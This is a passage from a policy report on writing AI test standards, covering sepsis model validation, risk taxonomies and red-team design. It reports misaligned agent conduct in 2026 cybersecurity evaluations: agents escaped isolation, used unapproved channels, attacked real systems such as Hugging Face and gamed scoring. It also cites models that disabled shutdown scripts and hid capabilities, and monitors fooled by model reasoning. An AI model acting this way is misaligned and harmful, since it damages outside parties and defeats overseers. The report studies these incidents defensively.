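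The test needs a lot of data. If a model catches about 60% of sepsis cases, estimating that share to within five percentage points takes roughly 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² = 369 cases. Across the four health systems in the 2026 study, 3.3% of visits involved sepsis, so a hospital with that rate would need about 11,000 visits. A small hospital might have to pool its data with data from similar hospitals, which partly defeats the purpose of testing locally.

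That study also provides real figures for the sixth step. It covered 227,091 visits and compared Epic's original model with version 2, a different kind of model that each site had tuned on its own past patients. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and version 2's from 0.82 to 0.92. With a pass mark of 0.80, chosen here only for illustration, the original would fail at its worst site and pass at its best, while version 2 would pass at every site, which is roughly how a test for local validity should work.

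But a requirement based on AUC alone would be too lenient. When the researchers set version 2 to catch 60% of cases, only 13% of its alerts at Michigan were right, and 26% at the best site. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. A good requirement would make testers report such exclusions, and perhaps count them as misses.

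Much has improved since 2021. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in November 2022 and trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis. Epic reports an AUC of 0.83–0.86 for version 2, close to what outside researchers found. The four-site study was not designed to measure whether the model saves lives, so that is still unclear, and its researchers still tell hospitals to validate the model locally. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

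### Security tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had broken into real outside systems. In these cases the evaluation caused the harm, so the requirements derived from them apply to testers.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the largest incident over six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluation group, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents (models acting on their own with software tools) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test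 was scored.

The investigators agreed with OpenAI on the dates and questions they would cover, which excluded OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes, and they expect some errors remain. Drafters can rely on the general course of events more than on any single count.

Anthropic described four smaller incidents in its September 2026 assessment, all in tests built by an outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected. One model published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. Another attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

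Anthropic changed its view of the causes after its first account. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the degree to which models behave as their developers intend. It relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which often described the surroundings as simulated. In September, it said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models said they believed.

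Anthropic had meanwhile restarted one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the record with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real had little effect on what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed recklessness and reasoning biased towards continuing the task, as well as the open connection. A standard based on the July account might have covered network settings but not the models' behaviour.

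The surrounding systems also contributed. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of the targets in OpenAI's test were impossible to break into in the intended way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. Anthropic did not specify in its instructions which systems were off limits.

The organisational failures are clearest in OpenAI's August technical report. Agents had used unapproved channels and reached the internet in May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

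The general hazard is that a system under test acts on people or systems outside the test and nobody stops it in time. This also applies to a trial of an email assistant that sends real messages to customers. Two requirements follow:

| Part of the requirement | Verified isolation | Live monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The system reaches something outside the declared scope | The system goes outside the scope and the run continues |
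| Test conditions | Before every run, someone who did not build the environment checks it from the inside. Testers confirm that the task is solvable and state its limits as instructions | A monitor that knows the scope follows actions and network traffic throughout. Testers plant harmless breaches and replay past incidents |
| Measurement | Number of reachable outside destinations that are not on an approved list | Share of breaches stopped before they take effect, delay in stopping the rest, and share of proper runs stopped by mistake |
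| Passing | None; no run starts before the check is complete | Values fixed in advance; an alert ends the run until a named person clears it |

Much of this requirement follows practices that Anthropic asked its outside testers to adopt (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026), including checking the isolation before every evaluation and telling the model "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that it can't. The requirement adds the independent checker, the planted breaches and the measurements because a list of good practices doesn't specify what result would count as a failure.

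The environments in Anthropic's incidents would have failed these tests because the internet connection was open. OpenAI's might have passed a connection check, because its agents got out through a flaw that nobody knew about. Anthropic therefore also asks testers to let the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real evaluation begins. Even that wouldn't cover an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given a model internet access that the model then used to take unauthorised actions. Tests that allow internet access have to rely mainly on monitoring.

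OpenAI's handling of the June alert would fail the monitoring requirement, since the run continued after the tool detected a problem. One of Anthropic's monitors would also fail, because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when Anthropic ran it on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. In fault-tree terms, the model's behaviour and the monitor's failure shared a cause, so multiplying their separate probabilities would have badly underestimated the risk. Testers should replay incidents both with and without the model's reasoning.

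A monitor can also pass the test by stopping every run. Anthropic found that the filters it uses to block misuse would have blocked three of the incidents, but the instructions for the exercise triggered them before the model had done anything wrong. The filters would block a legitimate security test just as quickly, so the requirement also counts proper runs stopped by mistake. Anthropic says its newer live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. A standard should require an outside check of that claim and of how many ordinary evaluations the monitors interrupt.

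Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic has also turned the incidents into tests of the models themselves. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated runs of a security exercise that had no solution within its limits. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

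Mythos 5 stands out in the test, but not every model that had failed in reality does. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked the real company that shared the fictional target's name, took a severely harmful action in only 22% of runs, so a pass mark strict enough to fail it would also fail both newer models. It is also unclear what a sound model would score, because the program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run the model had said, correctly, that the situation was in some way fake.

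### Preparing for the last accident

A standard built from cases can be criticized for preparing people only for accidents that have already happened, and Anthropic's experience supports that criticism. Before the incidents, its tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's limits. The tests now include such exercises, but the company thinks other gaps probably remain.

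Drafters can partly address this by using near misses. OpenAI's agents left warning signs two months before the attack, and a drafter who had seen those records could have written both requirements by June. But companies keep most such records to themselves and may not recognise them as warnings. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies systematically log incidents and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

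Generalising the hazard helps more, if drafters test for it in several settings. Anthropic gave its models ordinary programming tasks that they could finish only by breaking out of a simulated test environment. Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs, so the problem wasn't confined to security exercises. Mythos 5.1 never tried, so it would have scored perfectly on a standard that included only the programming scenario, yet it took severely harmful actions in a third of the security runs.

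Adversarial search can also find failures that have no precedent. But red teams can only test situations they can think of and build convincingly, and some models behave differently when they conclude that a situation isn't real.

These replies only partly answer the objection, so a standard should reserve some tests for failures that have not yet appeared in any case. It should also keep the old tests, since more than 100 health organisations were still using the original sepsis model four years after the Michigan study.

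## Choosing which risks the standard must cover

After drafters turn incident cases into test requirements, they still can't tell whether the requirements are complete. They can look for gaps by comparing them with the risk lists that governments and industry groups have published. These lists differ a lot, partly because they classify different things.

### Five lists

Two of the main risk lists are European. One is Annex III of the AI Act, and the other is the set of four risks that every signatory to the European Commission's voluntary code for general-purpose models must assess under its *Safety & Security Chapter*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists twelve risks in its generative AI profile, *NIST AI 600-1*. MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks, tests chatbots for the twelve hazards listed in the paper *AILuminate*. China's State Administration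 for Market Regulation lists 31 risks in five groups in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard for public generative AI services, which took effect in November 2025.

| List | Sorts by | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex III | Field of use | Biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential services and benefits; law enforcement; migration and border control; justice and democratic processes |
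| EU code | What a very capable model could do or enable | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
| NIST profile | A mixture of harms and causes | CBRN information or capabilities; confabulation (confidently stated falsehoods); dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias and homogenisation; human-AI configuration; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene, degrading or abusive content; value chain and component integration |
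| AILuminate | Type of harmful response | Three kinds of crime (violent, nonviolent and sex-related); sexual exploitation of children; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons; hate; defamation; privacy; intellectual property; sexual content; specialised advice, for instance on health or law |
| China's standard | Type of harmful content | Violations of "socialist core values" (8 risks); discrimination (9); commercial violations (5); violations of other people's rights (7); content too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive services (2) |

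No risk appears in all five lists. Weapons of mass destruction appear in three, and so do privacy and intellectual property, but not in the same three. Only NIST includes environmental impacts, only the EU code includes loss of control, and only China's standard includes incitement to subvert state power.

Entries that look alike can also differ in scope. The EU code's "cyber offence" covers large-scale attacks that a model makes possible, whereas NIST's "information security" also includes attacks on the AI system itself. AILuminate's "hate" category covers responses that attack a group of people, so it does not cover a CV tool that quietly gives women lower scores.

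### Four incidents in five lists

A drafter can see the gaps by trying to place actual kinds of failure. The four incidents below are invented.

| Incident | Annex III | EU code's four risks | NIST profile | AILuminate | China's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A CV tool ranks women lower | Employment | None | Harmful bias and homogenisation | None | Gender discrimination, but only in generated content |
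| A chatbot encourages a distressed user to self-harm | None | None | Dangerous, violent or hateful content; human-AI configuration | Suicide and self-harm | Endangering another person's physical or mental health |
| An office agent emails a customer's file to a stranger | None, unless the agent serves a listed use | None | Data privacy; information security | Privacy, but only in a single chat response | Privacy; personal information |
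| A chatbot helps a user to make a chemical weapon | None | CBRN | CBRN information or capabilities | Indiscriminate weapons | None by name; perhaps "other content prohibited by laws" |

Only NIST's list clearly covers all four incidents, because its entries are very broad. NIST's profile is voluntary guidance that organisations adapt for themselves, so matching an incident to an entry is only the first step in writing a test. AILuminate does not cover the hiring tool, but it includes more than 24,000 test prompts per language.

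Some of the gaps are deliberate. Annex III has no entry for weapons because EU legislators dealt with the most capable models in a different chapter of the Act. China's standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which helps to explain why it lists nine kinds of discriminatory content but not weapons. Chinese policy addresses weapons in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that version 2.0 of the framework added the misuse of AI for CBRN weapons and effects on the labour market.

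The current version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, sorts risks by where they arise. Some are inherent in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities, others come from applications, and the rest are wider effects on society. The framework counts bias as a flaw in algorithms and now has a separate category for agents. For the emailed customer file, that category suggests several possible causes: the agent had more permissions than it needed, an attacker had hijacked one of its tools, or it had kept something in memory that it should have deleted. These possible causes are more useful to a tester than the label "privacy". Testing for such leaks is also feasible, since *A five-step roadmap* mentions that Korea and Singapore recently finished joint tests of data leakage by agents.

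Because the lists don't map one to one, simply merging them would put the emailed file under several headings, and drafters could easily test for the same failure twice while missing another. It works better to label each test requirement by field of use, type of harm and the capability or flaw involved. The hiring case would be labelled "employment, discrimination, scoring of text". Drafters can then look for combinations that have no test, such as discrimination in education.

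### Criteria for including a risk

Nobody can test for everything on five lists, so drafters have to choose. They usually consider how severe a harm is, how likely it is, whether incident cases show that it happens, whether anyone can test for it, and whether another rule already covers it. These criteria are all sensible, but each can mislead.

Drafters often rank risks by multiplying severity by likelihood, but the ranking may depend on a likelihood that nobody knows. Suppose a biased hiring tool denies 5,000 people an interview every year, while a weapon made with a model's help would harm a million people. If the chance of such a weapon is 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected number of people harmed is 100 per year, far fewer than the hiring tool harms. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected number is 10,000, twice as many as the hiring tool harms. The ranking changes at 0.5% per year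 (5,000 / 1,000,000), and I doubt anyone could show convincingly whether the real chance is higher or lower.

 The calculation also counts a lost interview and a death as the same thing, one person harmed.

The EU code partly avoids this problem by listing features of a harm that can be assessed without estimating its probability, such as whether it spreads quickly, sets off other harms, is hard to reverse, or can result from the actions of very few people. These features work well for attacks and accidents but less well for slow harms, which can reach a great many people without ever looking urgent.

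Past frequency is a poor guide to likelihood when models are changing fast, so signatories to the code are also asked to consider where adoption and research are heading. Evidence from cases is limited in the same way. *A five-step roadmap* refers to an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy: if drafters wait for good evidence, people may get hurt in the meantime, but if they act early, they may write tests for the wrong thing. TC260's framework describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid what they could do during evaluations, and broke into real systems to improve their test scores. Those reports are a strong reason to include such behaviour now, but a drafter relying only on cases would have had to wait for them.

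Requiring risks to be testable can push drafters towards whatever is easy to measure. MLCommons left bias out of AILuminate's first version because the benchmark evaluates one prompt and one response, and assessing bias requires a longer context or repeated interactions. That limitation is a good reason to omit bias from a benchmark, but not from a standard. A testability requirement could also exclude catastrophic risks, since the Joint Research Centre finds that safety benchmarks for the code's four risks are still in development. It proposes using capability results together with safety benchmarks to decide which models need the most rigorous and costly evaluations.

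Existing rules can be a reason to include a risk or to leave it out. According to the AI Alliance, AILuminate's hazards centre on activities that are usually illegal in most jurisdictions, so there the law is a reason to test. Other drafters might leave out a risk because the law already deals with it, but a law can forbid a harm without giving anyone a way to detect it. For example, the newest of the nine banned practices in the Commission's *AI Act* overview, in effect from December 2026, covers AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, but someone still has to test whether an image generator will produce them.

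The AI Act applies similar criteria to its own list. Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses to Annex III after considering, among other things, the harm a use has already caused and how well existing law prevents that harm. But the Commission can only add uses within the eight existing areas, so adding a companion chatbot that fits none of them would require new legislation.

Drafters should explain in the standard why they left out any risk. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a missing risk was unimportant, covered elsewhere or too hard to test.

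### Catastrophic capabilities or present harms

People disagree most about whether standards should focus on capabilities that could lead to catastrophe or on discrimination and other harms that are already common.

The chairs and vice-chairs who led drafting of the EU code's safety chapter argue for a narrow scope in the statement they published with it. They want the Commission to say clearly that the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and warn that the Act's compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. NIST's January 2025 draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, has a similarly narrow subject, the deliberate misuse of powerful models.

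Part of the argument is legal. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and ordinary discrimination seldom meets that condition because weak models can also rank women lower. When providers look for further risks, the code requires them to draw on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and public mental health, but only the four named risks are always on the list.

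The other reason to limit the number of risks is that few people are qualified to test for them. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of a systemic risk. If 15 providers each released one model a year and tested it for four risks, the testing would take 15 × 4 × 20 = 1,200 team-days. Testing for twelve risks with the same care would take 3,600.

In March 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil-rights and civil-society groups asked NIST to treat discriminatory output as a kind of worst-case behaviour that testers must assess wherever civil-rights law applies (*Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, 2026). They also asked for benchmarks for particular fields, including housing, lending and employment, and separate results for each protected group.

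The groups argue that developers optimise their models for what evaluations measure, so a harm that the tests omit will get less attention. They also point out that public agencies already use AI models in housing, healthcare and benefits. NFHA tried out NIST's draft guidance by testing whether several language models steered homebuyers towards different areas by race. It concluded that the most important decisions came at the start, in defining what to measure, and that a well-run evaluation could still miss the worst harms. The letter doesn't report how often the models steered buyers, so it is better evidence of a gap in the guidance than of the size of the problem.

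The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The letter does not ask NIST to drop tests for catastrophic risks, and the chairs were writing about one chapter of a law that regulates hiring and welfare systems in other parts. It makes sense to test a model for help with weapons once, at the developer, and to test a hiring tool for discrimination where an employer will use it.

This division of work leaves a gap when people take an important question to a general chatbot. When a homebuyer asks where to live, the chatbot might steer them by race, but nobody has sold it as a housing system, and the risk isn't specific to the most capable models. The chairs' concern about scarce experts is weaker here, because a tester can send a chatbot thousands of paired questions fairly cheaply. A standard for general-purpose models could reasonably include a small set of such tests without taking much effort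 away from catastrophic risks.

### Why rights are hard to test

A tester can usually recognise instructions for making a weapon by reading one response. Discrimination normally shows up only in a comparison.

The NFHA letter distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means that people in different protected groups get different outputs for otherwise identical inputs, and testers can look for it by changing only a name. Disparate impact means that outcomes differ between groups, even if the system has no data on who belongs to which group. Measuring it requires data on real or realistic applicants, but companies often don't know their applicants' ethnicity or disabilities.

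Even with perfect data, there are several reasonable measures of fairness, and they can conflict. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a licence, which 50 of the men and 25 of the women have. A tool shortlists 80% of the licensed applicants and 20% of the others in both groups:

- Men: 40 licensed + 10 unlicensed = 50 shortlisted
- Women: 20 licensed + 15 unlicensed = 35 shortlisted

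The tool makes errors at the same rate for men and women, so by that measure it is fair. But women are shortlisted only 35/50 = 0.70 times as often as men, below the 0.80 used as a warning sign in an old American rule of thumb. Of those shortlisted, 80% of the men have a licence, compared with 57% of the women. No tool can make all three measures equal while the groups differ in this way. The choice between them depends on the law and on whether the job really needs the licence, so engineers can't settle it by testing.

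A single threshold can also be wrong for some kinds of discrimination. The invented CV tool from the name-swap test had a ratio of 0.85, so it would pass the 0.80 rule. But the CVs in that test differed only in their names, so qualifications can't explain the gap.

Other rights are even harder to measure. Nobody has a convincing score for whether a refused welfare claimant got a fair hearing, or an explanation good enough to let them challenge the decision.

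Standards and laws combine partial tests with procedural requirements. China's standard requires at least 50 test questions for each kind of discriminatory content. It also requires a set of questions that a model should answer, including ones about gender, age and health, so that a model can't do well by refusing to discuss these subjects. Both sets test what a model says about groups but don't test how it ranks individuals.

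For decisions about people, a standard without a pass mark can still require providers to report results by group. In its letter, NFHA also asks for human review, field testing and monitoring after release, and for legal and compliance staff to help design the evaluation. NFHA's own staff found invented content and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed, which supports the request for human review.

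Article 27 of the AI Act also requires public bodies and some private organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe who the system could harm and how they will oversee it and handle complaints. Most private employers don't have to do this, so applicants ranked by a CV tool will depend largely on the provider's own tests.

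## Planning and running a red-team exercise that others can use

A provider that wants to find failures nobody has reported yet will have to red-team its system. The results are useful to a drafter only if outsiders can see what the team tried and repeat what it found, and often they can't. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on well-known models. Only half led to published examples of specific harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of its cost. Whether outsiders can see and repeat the work depends largely on decisions the team makes before testing starts.

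### The question and the attacker

The team first has to decide whether to illustrate a few weaknesses, search widely for many kinds, or assess one in particular. A wide search suits a new product whose risks aren't yet known. A narrow question is easier to answer and act on. One example is whether applicants can raise their rank in a CV tool by adding text that the recruiter can't see.

Wide searches are often narrower than planned. Feffer and colleagues describe testers with little time who kept returning to the same risk because it was easy to get harmful answers there. The report of such an exercise lists many similar failures but leaves out the harder risks, and readers may take the omission as good news. A team should therefore list the important risks it did not probe.

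Some questions need other kinds of test besides red-teaming. NIST combined three kinds in a pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) uses model testing to confirm claimed capabilities, red-teaming to stress-test applications, and field testing to investigate how people normally use them. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing TV series without spoilers, planning meals around a diet, and planning trips without inventing facts. The tasks stood in for more serious ones. For example, NIST (2025) told the red teamers that spoilers represented private or dangerous information.

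Annotators labelled 508 dialogues, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST turned the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk, and published them for three of the applications:

| Application | Model testing (fixed prompts) | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

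Each kind of testing gave the worst score for a different application, so red-teaming alone would have made the TV guide and the meal planner look less risky. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers several explanations for the meal planner's result. Ordinary users may have missed faults that the annotators spotted, the model may handle single scripted questions badly, or the script may not have resembled real use. The pilot, with 19 field testers and scripts of three to eight prompts, was too small to settle this, and its scores have no margins of error. It is also unclear whether an application that keeps plot twists secret would do the same with medical records. Still, the pilot gives drafters a reason not to treat a red-team result as an overall safety score. NIST followed it in September 2026 with a planning manual for such evaluations.

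The team also needs a threat model. Microsoft's red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024, provides a good example. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe each attack by the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness that made it possible, and the impact. They advise starting with the impact and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it, because a team that starts from attack methods is less likely to find anything that matters in the real world.

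The actor a red team simulates doesn't have to be malicious. Microsoft's testers have posed as users in distress to see how a chatbot responds. To look for gender bias in an image generator, they wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it.

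An unrealistic attacker can make the results misleading, as a public competition to attack AI agents shows. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models of the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 generation in 41 scenarios. They used indirect prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply didn't reveal this. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

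The participants could read the whole conversation before attacking, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know this much. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates, which ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models, as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Without that explanation, a buyer could mistake 8.5% for the chance that someone will hijack an agent in normal use.

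### What to test and how much access to give

A red team can attack a model on its own or the whole system that contains it. Tests of the model alone are easier to repeat, and their results are relevant to every product built on it. Tests of the system cover the filters, data sources and ordinary software that real users and attackers encounter, but their results apply to only one configuration.

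Microsoft's experience suggests testing the whole system where possible. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attacks developed against a model may not work on the finished product, and teams who ignore the software around a model miss weaknesses there. One video-processing application had an outdated software component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems, however well the model behaved.

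For a CV tool, the obvious thing to test is the whole system, because that is what an employer buys. The provider of a general-purpose model can't test every product that others will build on it, so it may have to test the model plus a few typical set-ups. Either way, the report should describe the filters, settings and connected tools, because readers can't tell what the team attacked from the model's name alone.

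It also helps to check first what the system can do. Smaller models sometimes can't understand encoded instructions. Encoded attacks on them then fail for a reason unrelated to safety, and a report that counts those failures as resistance makes a weak model look robust.

Testers' access can range from what any customer has to a version without safeguards or the model's full internals. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowds of testers had only ordinary access, while experts sometimes got a version without safeguards. Ordinary access is closest to what most real attackers have, and Microsoft found that simple handwritten attacks often work as well as methods that need the model's internals. But when testers with ordinary access find nothing, they can't tell whether the model is sound or a filter happened to catch their attempts. They can find out by testing with the filter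 removed. The report should then specify which findings depended on the extra access.

With agents, testers also need a log of every action. The attacks in the competition were meant to leave no trace in the final reply, so a team that read only the replies would have missed most of them.

### People, time and money

Feffer and colleagues found three kinds of red team: handpicked specialists, crowds, and language models that attack other models. Specialists are essential for some subjects. At Microsoft, language models could reliably recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content but were less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. A developer's own staff know the product best, but Feffer and colleagues think those staff will probably never recommend blocking its release. None of the six exercises led a developer to withhold a model.

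The case for including the public in red-teaming is that in-house teams are often too alike and tend to look for harms the developer has already named. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three public exercises that the non-profit Humane Intelligence helped to run in late 2024. The first, part of the ARIA pilot, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. For the second, the organisers chose testers from the 30 highest scorers and brought them to a security conference for three days, where they attacked office software from four companies and judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for red teams. The third, run with Singapore's media and technology authority, tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

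These exercises show that a public body can recruit large and varied teams. It is much less certain whether such teams find more than specialists do, because Kennedy and colleagues focus on design and make no numerical comparison. Choosing the top scorers also favours people who are good at beating chatbots, though the organisers say the group still had varied backgrounds.

In Feffer and colleagues' cases, crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two of the developers' exercises lasted six or seven months. Short sessions push testers towards failures that are easy to find. Microsoft found that testers who read disturbing material need breaks and support, which should be in the budget from the start.

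Prizes can buy a lot of attacks for little money. The agent competition had a prize fund of $40,000, or about $4.60 per successful attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. It paid out $171,800 for over 62,000 successful attacks, or about $2.80 each. Neither per-attack figure includes the cost of staff, judging or computing.

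But several successful attacks can exploit the same weakness, so a report should group attacks by weakness before counting them. The earlier competition paid participants partly by their number of successes, which rewards people for repeating whatever works. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their data, but the set they kept for later testing still included 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant.

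### Manual or automated attack, and when to stop

Microsoft turned to automation because it had too many products to test by hand. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) likewise describes manual red-teaming as slow, costly and sometimes inconsistent. Programs can try thousands of variations of an attack and repeat each one to measure how often it works. People are better at noticing kinds of harm that nobody has defined yet, and at combining several small weaknesses into a serious attack. Teams therefore usually have people find a failure, then use programs to repeat and vary it.

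Repetition matters because models don't always respond in the same way. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally worked on, many failed. Even on the Claude and GPT models, where attacks were comparatively likely to work again, the organisers could say only that at least half did. A single alarming transcript is therefore weak evidence, and a report from a purely manual exercise may contain little else. A purely automated exercise can produce many attempts, but all of the same few types.

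The team should define what counts as a failure before the exercise starts. In the ARIA pilot, annotators judged whether an application had broken its rules. They answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times (15%). The rules covered spoilers, diets and travel facts. Discrimination or bad medical advice will presumably be harder to judge.

Reviewers also need to work independently of any automated judge. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise on agents by government institutes, in which human annotators could consult evaluations already made by two language models. This probably saved time, but it may also have made the annotators more likely to agree with the models. Annotators could avoid this bias by recording their own answers before seeing the models' evaluations.

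A team can stop at a fixed date, after a fixed number of attempts, or when it no longer finds anything new. A fixed date is the easiest to plan but can leave some risks almost untested. Waiting until attempts stop succeeding doesn't work well either. In the agent competition, successes against every model rose roughly in line with attempts until the end. It makes more sense to watch for new kinds of failure and set a minimum number of attempts for each risk.

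That minimum needs to be quite high because a clean record is weak evidence of safety here too. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the lowest rate in the competition, and attempts are independent, a team has a 61% chance of finding nothing in 100 attempts and a 5% chance of finding nothing in 600. A report of "no vulnerabilities found" should give the number of attempts and how varied they were. The team also needs a rule for stopping at once if a test starts to affect real people or outside systems, as happened in the 2026 escapes from test environments.

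### Do red teams test too little?

Feffer and colleagues report that, in all six exercises, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But they object to companies and officials presenting it as the answer to every concern about AI, which they say "verges on security theater". Developers often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether they had fixed the problems it exposed. Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers, which concentrated on threats and attack methods and paid less attention to who did the testing or what resources they used. Of these, 69 dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with failures that almost everyone rejects, such as leaks of private data.

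Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) take the criticism further in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. Military red teams questioned a plan's assumptions before anyone carried it out. AI red teams mostly attack finished models, so Majumdar and colleagues think these teams miss failures that come from the people and organisations around the model. They want red teams to examine seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all.

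Two earlier cases support this argument. Testers who only sent prompts to a model would not have found the unexplained setting in the invented nursing case, or learned how OpenAI's on-call staff would respond to the security alert of June 2026.

Microsoft's practitioners can partly answer this, because their team already attacks whole systems and plays ordinary users as well as criminals. It identifies risks and leaves the repairs to product teams. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim as making attacks more expensive through repeated rounds of attack and repair, and they expect regulation to help. They don't claim that this makes a product safe. Keeping the job narrow is also practical, since a red team that had to review the whole organisation would have less time for attacks that few other people know how to carry out.

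This reply covers the technology around the model but not the organisation. All five cases that Microsoft describes in detail concern what a product did or could be made to do, and none examines who approved the product, how customers set it up, or whether staff respond to warnings. But Majumdar and colleagues present no trial of their seven-stage scheme, and they concede that it would be hard to coordinate and that cybersecurity methods may not carry over to AI.

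A standard could keep the technical exercise and add a short test of the organisation, in which someone sends a planted finding through the normal reporting channel and checks who acts on it and how quickly. To learn about everyday use, drafters could add field tests like those *Reality Check* (2025) recommends, in which members of the public try a system under controlled but realistic conditions. Developers would struggle to prepare a system for questions from thousands of different people, so the results are less likely to be inflated.

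### A record that another team can use

Majumdar and colleagues also call for standard templates for reporting flaws, because a flaw in one AI system often affects others. Results from the agent competition support this. The organisers took the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% of the attacks worked, depending on the model, so other providers have good reason to want the details of such a finding.

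Publishing a working attack also helps attackers. Dziemian and colleagues released their test environments and 95 of the attacks. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes. A team can treat a single finding the same way by describing the general type of attack publicly and putting the exact materials in a restricted annex.

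There is no agreed format for such a record yet, and ISO/IEC's document on red-teaming is still a draft. The invented example below starts from Microsoft's five components and adds what a second team would need to repeat the test. It includes two comparisons, one with an unaltered CV and one with harmless hidden text, to help show whether the hidden instruction caused the higher rank.

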